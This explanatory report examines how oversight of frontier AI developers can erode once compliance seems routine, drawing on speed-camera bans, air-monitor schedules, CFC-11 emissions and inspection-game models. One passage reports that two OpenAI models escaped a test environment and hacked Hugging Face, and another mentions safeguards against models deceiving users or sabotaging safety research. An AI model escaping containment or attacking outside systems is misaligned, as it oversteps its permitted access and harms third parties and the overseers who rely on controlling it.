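# Keeping AI oversight in place after compliance becomes normal

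## Oversight, compliance and the AI rules in force

Oversight of artificial intelligence means the checking of AI developers and their systems by anyone able to act on the findings, including regulators, auditors, rival companies, users and a developer's own staff. Since 2023 governments have asked frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to test those models for dangerous abilities, publish how they manage the risks and report serious accidents. Some of these rules are laws and others are only promises. Such rules can fail early, because companies ignore them, or late, once nearly every company obeys and the checking starts to look like a waste of money. Late failures have a long history in fields that have been inspected for decades, such as air quality, banking and aviation, but most AI rules are too new to have had one.

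A hypothetical regulator oversees a hundred firms and audits twenty of them at random each year. For three years the auditors find nothing wrong, and a legislator who has to cut a budget asks why the audits should continue.

If an audit always catches a violation, the regulator's sixty clean audits make widespread cheating unlikely. Had five of the hundred firms broken the rule every year, the chance of drawing none of them in three years would be about 3 percent. But a single persistent violator would escape each year's draw with probability 0.8, and all three draws with probability 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

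Neither figure is enough to settle the legislator's budget question, though, which is how often firms would break the rule if the audits stopped. The audits measured only how often firms break it while auditors are around. The firms may be willing to comply without audits, in which case the audits are no longer needed, or the audits may be the reason the record is clean. Both explanations predict clean audits, so sixty of them, or even six hundred, are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

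An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a firm $1 million a year, and that getting caught costs it $10 million. Cheating loses money as long as the chance of an audit is above one in ten. With twenty audits a year for a hundred firms, the chance is one in five, so the firm complies. If the programme is cut to five audits, the chance drops to one in twenty and the expected penalty to $500,000, so cheating pays. Nothing in the three clean years would have given warning of this. Detection would also be slow. If three of the hundred firms began to cheat, five random audits a year would miss all three about 86% of the time.

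Compliance here means doing what a rule or public commitment requires, rather than reporting that one does. The firm in the example shows *monitoring-dependent compliance*: it would stop complying if the checks stopped. *Self-sustaining compliance* would continue without checks because of habit, conviction, customer demand or equipment the firm has already paid for. A company can show both kinds at once, keeping up the tests its customers ask about while dropping the ones they never see.

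Monitoring is the part of oversight that gathers information, through inspections, audits, tests and logs. A fall in monitoring is *erosion* if it leaves violations more likely or harder to detect than the rule's makers intended. It is a *warranted reduction* if evidence shows that less monitoring gives the same protection. Both look the same in a budget at first, so only the evidence behind a cut distinguishes them, and a clean compliance record is not enough evidence by itself.

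### The main rules in December 2026

Three American states have laws aimed at frontier developers. The first, California's SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which describes the risks the company tests for and what it will do at set levels of risk. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

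New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three laws to require annual audits by independent third parties, starting in 2028. All three cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models had crossed that threshold when Mondaq published *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

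The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, with safety and security duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Most large developers meet these duties by signing a Code of Practice that covers testing, security, internal governance and incident reports. The European AI Office checks compliance. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, signatories had to follow the Code from August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance some other way.

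The US federal government relies on AI companies' consent to oversee their models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, some before release, under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026). An executive order of 2 June added a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. The administration had still not released the framework's text on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in asking the president to do so. Without the text, outsiders could not tell what the companies had agreed to or whether they were complying.

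Then came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text of 308 words. President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and tries to ensure that they do not break into other systems.
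2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and oversees the repairs.

The government appoints no auditor under the accord and prescribes no testing method, so in practice each company chooses its own examiner. No one can enforce the text in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign. The White House did not directly answer reporters who asked how the administration would monitor the companies, KSL reported. In the same story, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the voluntary commitments of the Biden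 years had at least contained specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Without such specifics, outsiders have little basis for assessing a signatory.

### How far developers comply

Anyone can confirm online that a company has published a safety framework. Following the framework involves many decisions inside the company, such as which tests to run, how hard to push the model in them, and whether to hold back a release when a result is bad. Outsiders see very few of these decisions, and most of the evidence on compliance is about documents instead.

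That is partly by design. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explain that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify anything, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two positions are closer than they sound. California's attorney general can pursue a company over a false statement but has no routine way to find out that it is false, and Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Their report is a guide to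 implementing the law and does not provide scores.

The nearest thing to a compliance rate comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored sixteen companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places, each scoring at least 66 percent. Their average of 74.4 percent is respectable for promises nobody could enforce. But the scores were based on public information, so a company would lose marks for work it didn't disclose and might gain them for work it claimed but hadn't done.

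Scores drop sharply when the frameworks are graded on what they bind a company to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, using criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied all of its peers' leading practices would score 54 percent, three times the median of around 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Their more awkward finding is that many commitments are so vague that a reader cannot tell whether the company has kept them.

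A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the problem. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model reaches "high" cybersecurity risk, to guard against the model deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards and so had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It had tried to clarify the passage in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI therefore wrote the rule and then interpreted it when the rule began to constrain the company. The Midas Project may well have been wrong, but outsiders have no good way to check.

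The broadest survey is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades measure quality against an absolute standard, so a company could keep all its promises and still do badly. Some of the findings do concern compliance, however. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework. xAI had one, but the reviewers found no procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions. They also noted that four leading companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause development.

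Signing a code or posting a disclosure is a poor guide to the rest of a company's conduct. Mistral, last in the institute's ranking, has signed the EU Code of Practice. Its low ranking alone does not put it in breach, since the safety duties apply only to the largest models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared 18 models from signatories with 21 from other developers. The signatories disclosed more, but almost all of their advantage lay in documents about permitted uses, which a company selling access to a model needs anyway. They were no more open than the rest about training data and computing costs. In California, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted disclosures under AB 2013, a separate law on training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's entry, which lists publicly available data, data from partners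 and data from users and researchers, a description that would fit almost any language model.

Compliance has been easy partly because lawmakers have asked for little that was new. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. High compliance with these laws is therefore weak evidence of how firms would respond to a rule that hurt their business.

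The rules also don't cover some incidents. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. No disclosure rule applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so OpenAI could have said nothing and still met its reporting duties. OpenAI afterwards asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in November, he relied on old, general-purpose grounds, arguing that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. OpenAI answered that every major lab faces the same difficulty and that it has been open about its own. Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such attacks,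 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), so the state did not know how many there had been.

AI oversight is therefore only partly in the position of the regulator with sixty clean audits. The leading American developers publish safety frameworks and update them as legal deadlines approach, so compliance has become normal in that narrow respect. But there is no clean record of developers following those frameworks, because nobody has been checking systematically, and the incidents of 2026 give little reason to expect that checks would find no problems. Much of the planned oversight has also yet to start. New York's law is not in force. The proposals that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would make independent testing compulsory in California, but they are only recommendations (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens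 Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Illinois's annual audits are due to begin in 2028, so the earliest that state could have three clean years to argue over is the end of 2030.

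## What happens to compliance when monitoring stops

No government has yet ended an established system of checks on AI developers, so nobody knows how developers would respond. Governments have ended checks in other fields, but only a few of those cases include measurements of behaviour afterwards, partly because an agency that stops enforcing a rule often stops counting violations too.

### Speed cameras

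The Canadian province of Ontario banned municipal speed cameras from 14 November 2025, after its towns and cities had installed more than 700 since 2019. The Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures* gives the province's main complaint, which is that cameras fine drivers weeks after the offence and do not stop speeding as it happens. Ottawa kept measuring speeds at its original camera sites, all near schools, after the tickets stopped. The table combines staff figures that Global News reported in spring 2026 with two earlier readings from Bulldog Ottawa's *City Defends Automatic Speed Cameras*.

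| When the city measured | Drivers within the limit | Drivers far above it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cameras | 16% | 14% |
| Within three months of installation | 57% | – |
| After one year | 69% | – |
| After four years | 87% | 0.3% |
| One week after the ban | 62% | 2.2% |
| Twelve weeks after the ban | 41% | 4.5% |

Compliance had risen by 71 percentage points. Twelve weeks after the ban, it had fallen by 46 points, leaving a gain of 25. The drop in the first week is the most informative figure, because a week is too short for a habit to fade. Many drivers had evidently been slowing down because of the camera, and they stopped doing so when they heard it was off.

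The 25 remaining points are harder to interpret. The staff called their data preliminary, and technical problems limited them to six of the eight sites. Crews were also still installing the large warning signs that the province had ordered to replace the cameras. CBC News' *Most drivers speeding at 8 former camera sites, city data shows* (2026) reported that fewer than half of drivers across the eight sites kept to the limit in May. At the six sites listed in HeadTopics' *Ottawa Speeds Rise in School Zones After Camera Ban*, compliance by October ranged from 22 percent on Longfields Drive, where it had been 91 percent a year earlier, to 58 percent on Smyth Road.

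Compliance has not fallen all the way back to 16 percent, but habit may not be the reason. By November the new signs stood at all 72 former school sites. Ottawa police had also issued 35,590 tickets and warnings for traffic offences in 2026, up from 26,680 in the same period of 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Ottawa traffic calming at former speed camera sites delayed until end*. Some drivers who still comply may be responding to the police.

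Eade (2026), in *Less than 50% of drivers following speed limit*, a post on an Ottawa transport forum, thinks the alarm is overdone. With the cameras in place, drivers had averaged 10 to 18 percent below the limit. By May they averaged no more than 10 percent above it at seven of the eight sites, which Eade considers normal driving. This is a fair criticism of the compliance rate, which counts a driver doing 41 in a 40 zone the same as one doing 70. Dangerous speeding has also come back more slowly than ordinary speeding, though after twelve weeks it was fifteen times as common as it had been with the cameras. But if drivers have returned to what they consider normal, four years of cameras did not change their idea of normal.

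The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) covers a larger sample. Staff ran three-day speed studies at 104 former camera sites and compared the results with the cameras' own readings, after checking that the two methods agreed to within 1 km/h. The share of vehicles over the limit rose from about 20 percent to 44 percent, and the share more than 10 km/h over it rose from 2.0 to 8.1 percent. The Canadian Press' *Speeding spiked in Toronto after province pulled speed cameras* (2026) reports that speeds went up at 101 of the 104 sites. There are too few deaths to draw conclusions from yet. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of the four previous years.

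Because Ontario banned every camera on the same day, neither city has a comparison group of streets that kept theirs. *Enforcement and behavior* (Factor, Haviv and Keren, 2023) comes closer to having one. It covers Israel's suspension of tickets from its automatic cameras, which were left standing. The study used three years of data on fatal and severe crashes to compare casualties within 1 km of a camera with casualties more than 5 km from one. While tickets were being issued, crashes near cameras caused 22 percent fewer casualties. After the suspension, the difference disappeared. A general change in Israeli driving would not explain that, since it should have affected both groups of roads. The cameras' presence was not enough to preserve the benefit without the fines.

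### Air monitors with days off

Drivers may be a special case, because speeding takes no preparation, while a factory that has bought pollution filters cannot quickly remove them. Air monitoring in the United States can show how much industrial compliance varies with the presence of a monitor.

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges counties by readings from local monitors. A county whose air fails the standard faces expensive controls on its factories. Many particle monitors need a technician to change a filter by hand, so to save money the EPA let hundreds of them run only one day in six, on a calendar it publishes in advance.

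*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap disappeared after the closure.

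Local governments probably contributed to this, since factory operators rarely know last month's county readings. On bad-air days, cities issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that cities were 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a monitoring day.

The 1.6 percent gap between monitoring days and other days is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. The change in local emissions may be larger, because the satellite also picks up particles that have drifted in from elsewhere. Even so, most of what kept the air clean on monitoring days seems to have kept working on the other days. The monitor closures also suggest this. After a monitor shut permanently, pollution on the former monitoring days rose to the level of the other days, which hardly changed. That is a much milder effect than the one in Ottawa. But regulation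 in the county continued after a monitor closed. Factories still had permits and other monitors often remained, so Zou's evidence does not cover a complete withdrawal of checks.

State and local agencies run the air pollution monitors and can choose when to switch them off. The agency that runs a monitor often forecasts the pollution as well, and federal rules let a monitor miss up to 25 percent of its readings each quarter without penalty. In September 2013, officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for thirteen days around that time, which the EPA blamed on a malfunction. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines that monitor's record around 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally delivered 88 percent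 of its scheduled readings, but the rate fell by 28 percentage points on alert days.

Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors across the country. To separate real patterns from coincidence, they reran the test on each monitor with randomly chosen alert dates and looked for monitors whose actual record stood out. These suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, and monitors in counties failing the standard were 64 percent more likely to look suspicious than others in the same state. EPA officials said agencies may take monitors down for maintenance so that they are ready for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues cannot rule out this innocent explanation for any single monitor, but it does not easily explain why monitors in failing counties are more likely to look suspicious. The motive would matter less if a rule penalised missing data.

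The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared modelled pollution at 1,187 sites on days when the monitors were on and off, from 2014 to 2020. At sites that monitored one day in three, pollution was about 9 percent higher on days when the monitors were off. At daily sites, which have no scheduled days off, it was about 4 percent higher during outages. In a separate check of individual sites, 36 percent of the part-time monitors had significantly dirtier air when they were off, compared with 4 percent of the daily ones. Counting the unmonitored pollution would have moved 18 percent of the sites with such gaps from passing the standard to failing it.

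These results differ from Zou's, which showed the gap at one-in-six sites and no significant gap at one-in-three sites. The Inspector General's result for one-in-six sites was inconclusive. The two analyses cover different years and use different measurements. The Inspector General's model draws partly on readings from ground monitors, which could distort a comparison between monitored and unmonitored days. The Inspector General also found no proof of bad intent at any site, and industry representatives told the EPA that timing production to the monitoring calendar would not be profitable. The case for some response to monitoring is good, but the size and location of that response are still uncertain.

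### The banned gas that came back

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has come about as close to universal compliance as any international agreement. Every country has ratified it, and by 2010 it had ended all reported production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam and refrigerators. Emissions should then have fallen steadily as the gas left in old foam and appliances leaked out.

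Emissions of CFC-11 began to rise in 2013. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel, put average emissions for 2014 to 2016 at 67,000 tonnes a year, about 13,000 tonnes above the average for 2002 to 2012. Governments were still reporting production close to zero. The evidence came from two research networks that sample the air at remote stations, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's network and the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). The decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed from 0.8 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres grew at the same time, so the source had to be mostly in the north.

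Scientists announced the finding in 2018, five years after the rise began. They needed instruments downwind to find the source. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan picked up plumes of CFC-11, which researchers traced to eastern China using weather models. Emissions there had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly 60 percent of the global increase (plus or minus 40 points). Factories were most likely making new CFC-11 for foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, identified illegal plants in China that were doing so.

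Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in 2019, back to their earlier level. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, credits the swift response of the treaty's members, and China did step up enforcement. But exposure may not fully explain the fall. Two chemicals associated with CFC-11 production had already declined in eastern China around 2016 and 2017, before the announcement, so some factories may have been cutting back by then. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the episode released 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes in total and will delay the ozone layer's recovery by about a year, or up to three years over Antarctica.

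Nobody had cancelled inspections in this case. The treaty relied on countries' reports about themselves, which showed no violation the whole time it was happening. A measurement outside the control of the factories and their government exposed it. But there were too few measuring stations to locate the rest of the emissions, and UNEP still describes significant gaps in the sampling networks.

The same networks have since found a longer-lasting discrepancy. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making HCFC-22, an ingredient of Teflon. A 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". In 2023 the world released about 14,000 tonnes, five times what countries had been reporting each year, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. About 40 percent came from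 eastern China, where emissions had fallen by 30 percent since 2019, far less than the amendment should have achieved. The treaty's secretariat told reporters that it takes countries' figures for destroyed gas at face value and was investigating no cases of non-compliance.

HFC-23 is evidence against the idea that installed equipment keeps firms compliant, because a plant can own an incinerator and still vent the gas. Chinese plants had already received billions of dollars, through a UN scheme and later from their own government, to install and run incinerators that can destroy at least 99 percent of the gas. Running one costs $5 to $9 per kilogram destroyed, so burning the whole 14,000 tonnes would cost $70 million to $126 million a year. That is cheap for the climate benefit, but a plant that no longer gets a subsidy has to pay it out of profit. Nobody has shown how many incinerators stand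 idle, and some of the gas comes from other industrial processes.

Detection could get harder too. AGAGE's 16 stations cannot measure HFC-23 emissions from India, Russia or much of inland China. NASA's earth science division helps fund five of the stations, and in May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut that division's budget by half. The network's grants were still active at the start of that month.

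### Drivers who stay slow

Some compliance lasts. In *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2022), Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler followed Czech drivers who had received a speeding ticket from a camera. The drivers slowed down immediately and had not relapsed two years later. In Toronto, the city moved its early speed cameras from site to site. The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023) measured speeds at 39 sites between 28 and 45 days after the camera had left and found that part of the reduction remained.

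Neither result shows what happens when enforcement ends. The Czech cameras were still working two years later, so ticketed drivers may have kept their speed down because they had become more careful, or only because they had learned that the cameras catch people. In Toronto the camera had left one street, but the programme was still running, and as far as drivers knew the camera might return the following month. After the 2025 ban, drivers no longer had that reason to be careful, and speeds rose almost everywhere.

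Better evidence of self-sustaining compliance comes from places where checks really stopped. In Ottawa, about a quarter of the drivers who had started obeying the speed limit still obeyed it twelve weeks later. Overall pollution changed little after air monitors closed, so nearly all of the gain in compliance lasted there, perhaps because so much pollution control consists of equipment.

### What an AI developer could drop overnight

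Drivers can start speeding again quickly, without dismantling anything, and it saves them time immediately. Developers can drop many of a safety framework's requirements in the same way. When a rival is about to launch, a company can save time at once by spending fewer weeks trying to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model, giving outside evaluators less time, or releasing the model despite a worrying result. Written promises are just as easy to undo, as developers showed when they weakened their pledges to pause development.

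The company can also restore the effort before an auditor arrives. Illinois's annual audits could have the same problem as the one-in-six-day calendar if developers know which weeks the auditors will examine. Auditors who sample records from the whole year would be harder to prepare for. They would still have to rely heavily on those records, because a skipped test can't be detected from outside the way a distant station can detect a gas.

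Other safeguards would probably outlast a lapse in oversight, at least for a while, because they are built into developers' systems. These include access controls around model weights (the files that contain a trained model), isolated computers for risky tests, logging systems, and automatic tests that run on each new version. Removing them takes work and might break something else, and business customers may insist on some of them.

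Most AI safeguards still cost money to run, which makes them more like the Chinese incinerators than the speed humps that Ottawa plans to finish by the end of 2027, which slow traffic without anyone paying to operate them. An AI system that screens another model's output for signs of misuse takes computing power on every request, and its alerts are useless unless someone reads them. The closest equivalent to a speed hump may be a training decision, such as leaving documents on how to make biological weapons out of the training data. The developer cannot quietly reverse that decision in a finished model without training it further, but has to make it again for the next model.

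## Why inspectors check less when violations are rare

Ontario's speed cameras stopped because the province banned them, but monitoring usually fades more gradually, often because inspectors themselves cut back. An agency with more work than staff moves people away from places where they keep finding no violations. These moves can add up to a bad policy even when each one is sensible. Economists study this problem with the inspection game, a model in which an inspector chooses whether to check and a firm chooses whether to violate, each without knowing the other's choice.

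### The game in four numbers

A firm gains g by violating the rule and pays a fine F if the inspector catches it. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violation is worth v, perhaps as a bonus, a promotion or good publicity. Let g = 2, F = 20, k = 1 and v = 10, and assume for now that an inspection never misses a violation.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
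| Firm violates | Firm −18, inspector +9 | Firm +2, inspector 0 |
| Firm complies | Firm 0, inspector −1 | Firm 0, inspector 0 |

Full compliance can't last in this game because it gives the inspector no reason to inspect. If every firm complies, each inspection costs 1 and finds nothing, so the inspector stops. A firm can then earn 2 by violating at no risk, so firms violate. Each inspection now earns 9, so the inspector comes back and the firms return to complying.

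The game is in equilibrium only when neither side has a reason to change its rate. Let p be the share of firms that the inspector checks. A firm that violates gains g but pays a fine F if caught, so it expects to earn g − pF. Complying is at least as good once p reaches g/F, which is 2/20, or 10 percent. Let q be the share of firms that violate. An inspection costs k and is worth v if it finds a violation, so it earns qv − k on average. Inspecting at least breaks even once q reaches k/v, which is 1/10, also 10 percent. At exactly these two rates, both sides are indifferent. Out of 100 firms, ten violate and the inspector checks ten, catching one violator on average.

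The inspection rate depends on the firm's gain and fine, and the violation rate depends on the inspector's cost and reward. If the fine doubles to 40, firms at first face an expected penalty of 4 for a gain of 2, so they comply. The inspector then finds too few violations to cover the cost of inspecting, and cuts back. Inspections keep falling until they reach 5 percent, half the earlier rate, where violating is again as good as complying. Violations climb back to 10 percent, the same rate as before the fine doubled.

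Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about police and criminals in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, and argued that governments should change the police's payoffs instead. In the example, either doubling the inspector's reward to 20 or halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate.

| Per 100 firms | Inspections | Violations | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 10 | 1 |
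| Fine doubled | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Inspector's reward doubled | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

A legislator would see only the last column, which shows the number of violations caught. Doubling either the fine or the reward halves that number, but only doubling the reward reduces the number of violations committed. After the fine was doubled, a legislator could see that fewer offenders were caught, conclude that the higher fine had worked, and approve the cut in inspections as well.

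### Whether higher fines really do nothing

People only partly follow the model. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game for money in a Leipzig laboratory. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. Stealing earned 5 points, and the fine was either 6 or 25. In equilibrium, the higher fine should cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and leave theft at 50 percent.

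Theft and inspections were both less frequent when the fine was higher. In the first of two experiments, the theft rate was typically 54–66 percent with the low fine and 33–46 percent with the high one. The inspection rate fell from around 48–56 percent to around 31–40 percent. The second experiment, which started with the high fine, showed the same pattern. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern in simulations by making the players' decisions about half random. They concluded that punishment deters because people are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes.

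That is encouraging for anyone who wants to deter violations with fines, but the inspectors still checked less when the fine went up. The players had only fifteen rounds at each fine. An agency that studies its results for years has longer to learn that its inspections find little, and might end up closer to the theoretical prediction. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the penalty result to an AI system that solves tasks and an auditor that checks its work. It cites these laboratory findings as a reason to judge such systems by the behaviour they learn in training, since the formula may not predict it.

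A more basic objection is that the fine can change the inspector's reward. If inspectors keep the fines they impose, or get more credit for a bigger case, then v rises with F, and a higher fine reduces violations after all. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes an inspector who collects the fine and bears a loss equal to the violator's gain g whenever a violator escapes. An inspection catches a violator with probability λ. A caught firm forfeits g and also pays a fine f, and the equilibrium violation rate is k/(λ(g + f)).

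With k = 1, g = 2, f = 18 and perfect detection, 5 percent of firms violate, and a larger fine lowers the rate. If inspections miss half of all violations, the rate doubles to 10 percent, and the inspector has to check twice as many firms to deter them. This is a concern for AI because evaluators cannot be sure of finding every dangerous ability an AI system has.

*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes the objection about tax evasion, calling Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. Tsebelis had already defended the result in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two richer models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more choices than obeying or offending. In both, penalties still changed how the police behaved but not the amount of crime. The dispute matters less for a regulator that has a fixed budget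 and hands its fines to the treasury, since raising the fine may hardly change its own reward.

### Promising to keep checking

Suppose a law requires the inspector to check 11 of every 100 firms, chosen at random. With the original numbers, a violator expects to pay 2.2 for a gain of 2, so every firm complies. The equilibrium had ten inspections and ten violations, so a binding promise to make one more inspection prevents all ten violations. Real firms with more to gain would still violate, but an inspection rate slightly above g/F for the typical firm should prevent most violations.

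The promise is hard to keep because eleven inspections a year cost 11 and find nothing. In the equilibrium, the inspector broke even, since ten inspections cost 10 and led to one catch worth 10. Once firms believe the inspections will happen, the inspector can save the full 11 by quietly skipping this year's round, and the firms won't find out until later. The regulator with sixty clean audits has the same incentive to skip them if the audits are what keeps the firms honest.

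Legislators can promise a rate of inspection, but they usually delegate the work to an agency. Dilmé and Garrett (2015) point out in *Residual Deterrence* that the agency's motives may differ from the government's, and that firms may not believe an announced rate. They expect firms to judge the risk from what inspectors have done in the past.

An inspector who hasn't promised to keep checking might do so anyway to stay informed. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models opportunities to break the rules that come and go unseen, as when someone discovers a new accounting loophole and the authorities later close it. Catching a violator proves that the opportunity exists, while an inspection that finds nothing makes the inspector less suspicious.

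An inspector who checks only when the current odds of a catch justify the cost will stop after enough clean results, and will then have no data that could show the danger returning. In the long run, this inspector does no better than one who ignores the data and goes by the average risk. The best policy keeps some checks running even when the odds of a catch don't seem to justify them, because they reveal when conditions change. Firms also violate less when they know the inspector wants fresh data, so the inspector's interest in information partly substitutes for a commitment to keep checking.

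Che and colleagues find that this benefit disappears if firms see the same data as the inspector. A firm that can work out how suspicious the inspector is at each moment can adjust its behaviour accordingly. Publishing every audit result promptly would help public accountability but might also show firms when it is safe to cheat.

### The quiet after a conviction

Catching one offender can deter others for a while, even if the inspectors then lose interest. Dilmé and Garrett call this residual deterrence and collect examples of it. Bread manufacturers cut their mark-ups after the US Department of Justice prosecuted price-fixing in their region. When a paper mill was fined for water pollution, other mills in the same state complied better the following year. Police crackdowns on drunk driving have continued to reduce offending after they ended.

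One explanation adds a cost to the inspection game. A regulator has to pay to start inspecting a market, and may have to pay to stop, because it must retrain staff, buy equipment or learn how the industry works. Firms learn from a conviction that the regulator is currently active. Because stopping and restarting are expensive, the regulator may well stay active for a while even when there is little to find, so firms hold off offending. In the version of the model where some firms gain more from offending than others, firms think it more likely that the regulator has left the longer they go without seeing a conviction. Eventually they offend again, at a steady rate, until the next conviction.

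In this model, a permanently higher penalty can raise the average rate of offending in the long run. The regulator inspects less, as in the basic game, so it wins fewer convictions and there are fewer quiet periods after them. Dilmé and Garrett caution that this result depends on the model's details.

If California wins its case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, a quiet period at other developers would fit this pattern. Officials could easily mistake it for a lasting change and wind down the investigation unit. Switching costs are also likely to be high in AI, because evaluators need time to learn a company's systems and build tests for them. In the model, higher switching costs make the quiet period last longer, but a higher cost of *starting* to inspect also raises the long-run rate of offending. This is a reason to keep a trained team in place between cases.

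### Rewarding the inspector

Tsebelis's remedy was to improve the inspector's payoffs, and the obvious way to do that is to pay a bonus for each violation caught. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested larger rewards for inspectors in a laboratory experiment with 200 people. The inspectors checked more, and the other players stole less. Theory predicted only the fall in theft, so on this evidence bonuses work somewhat better than expected.

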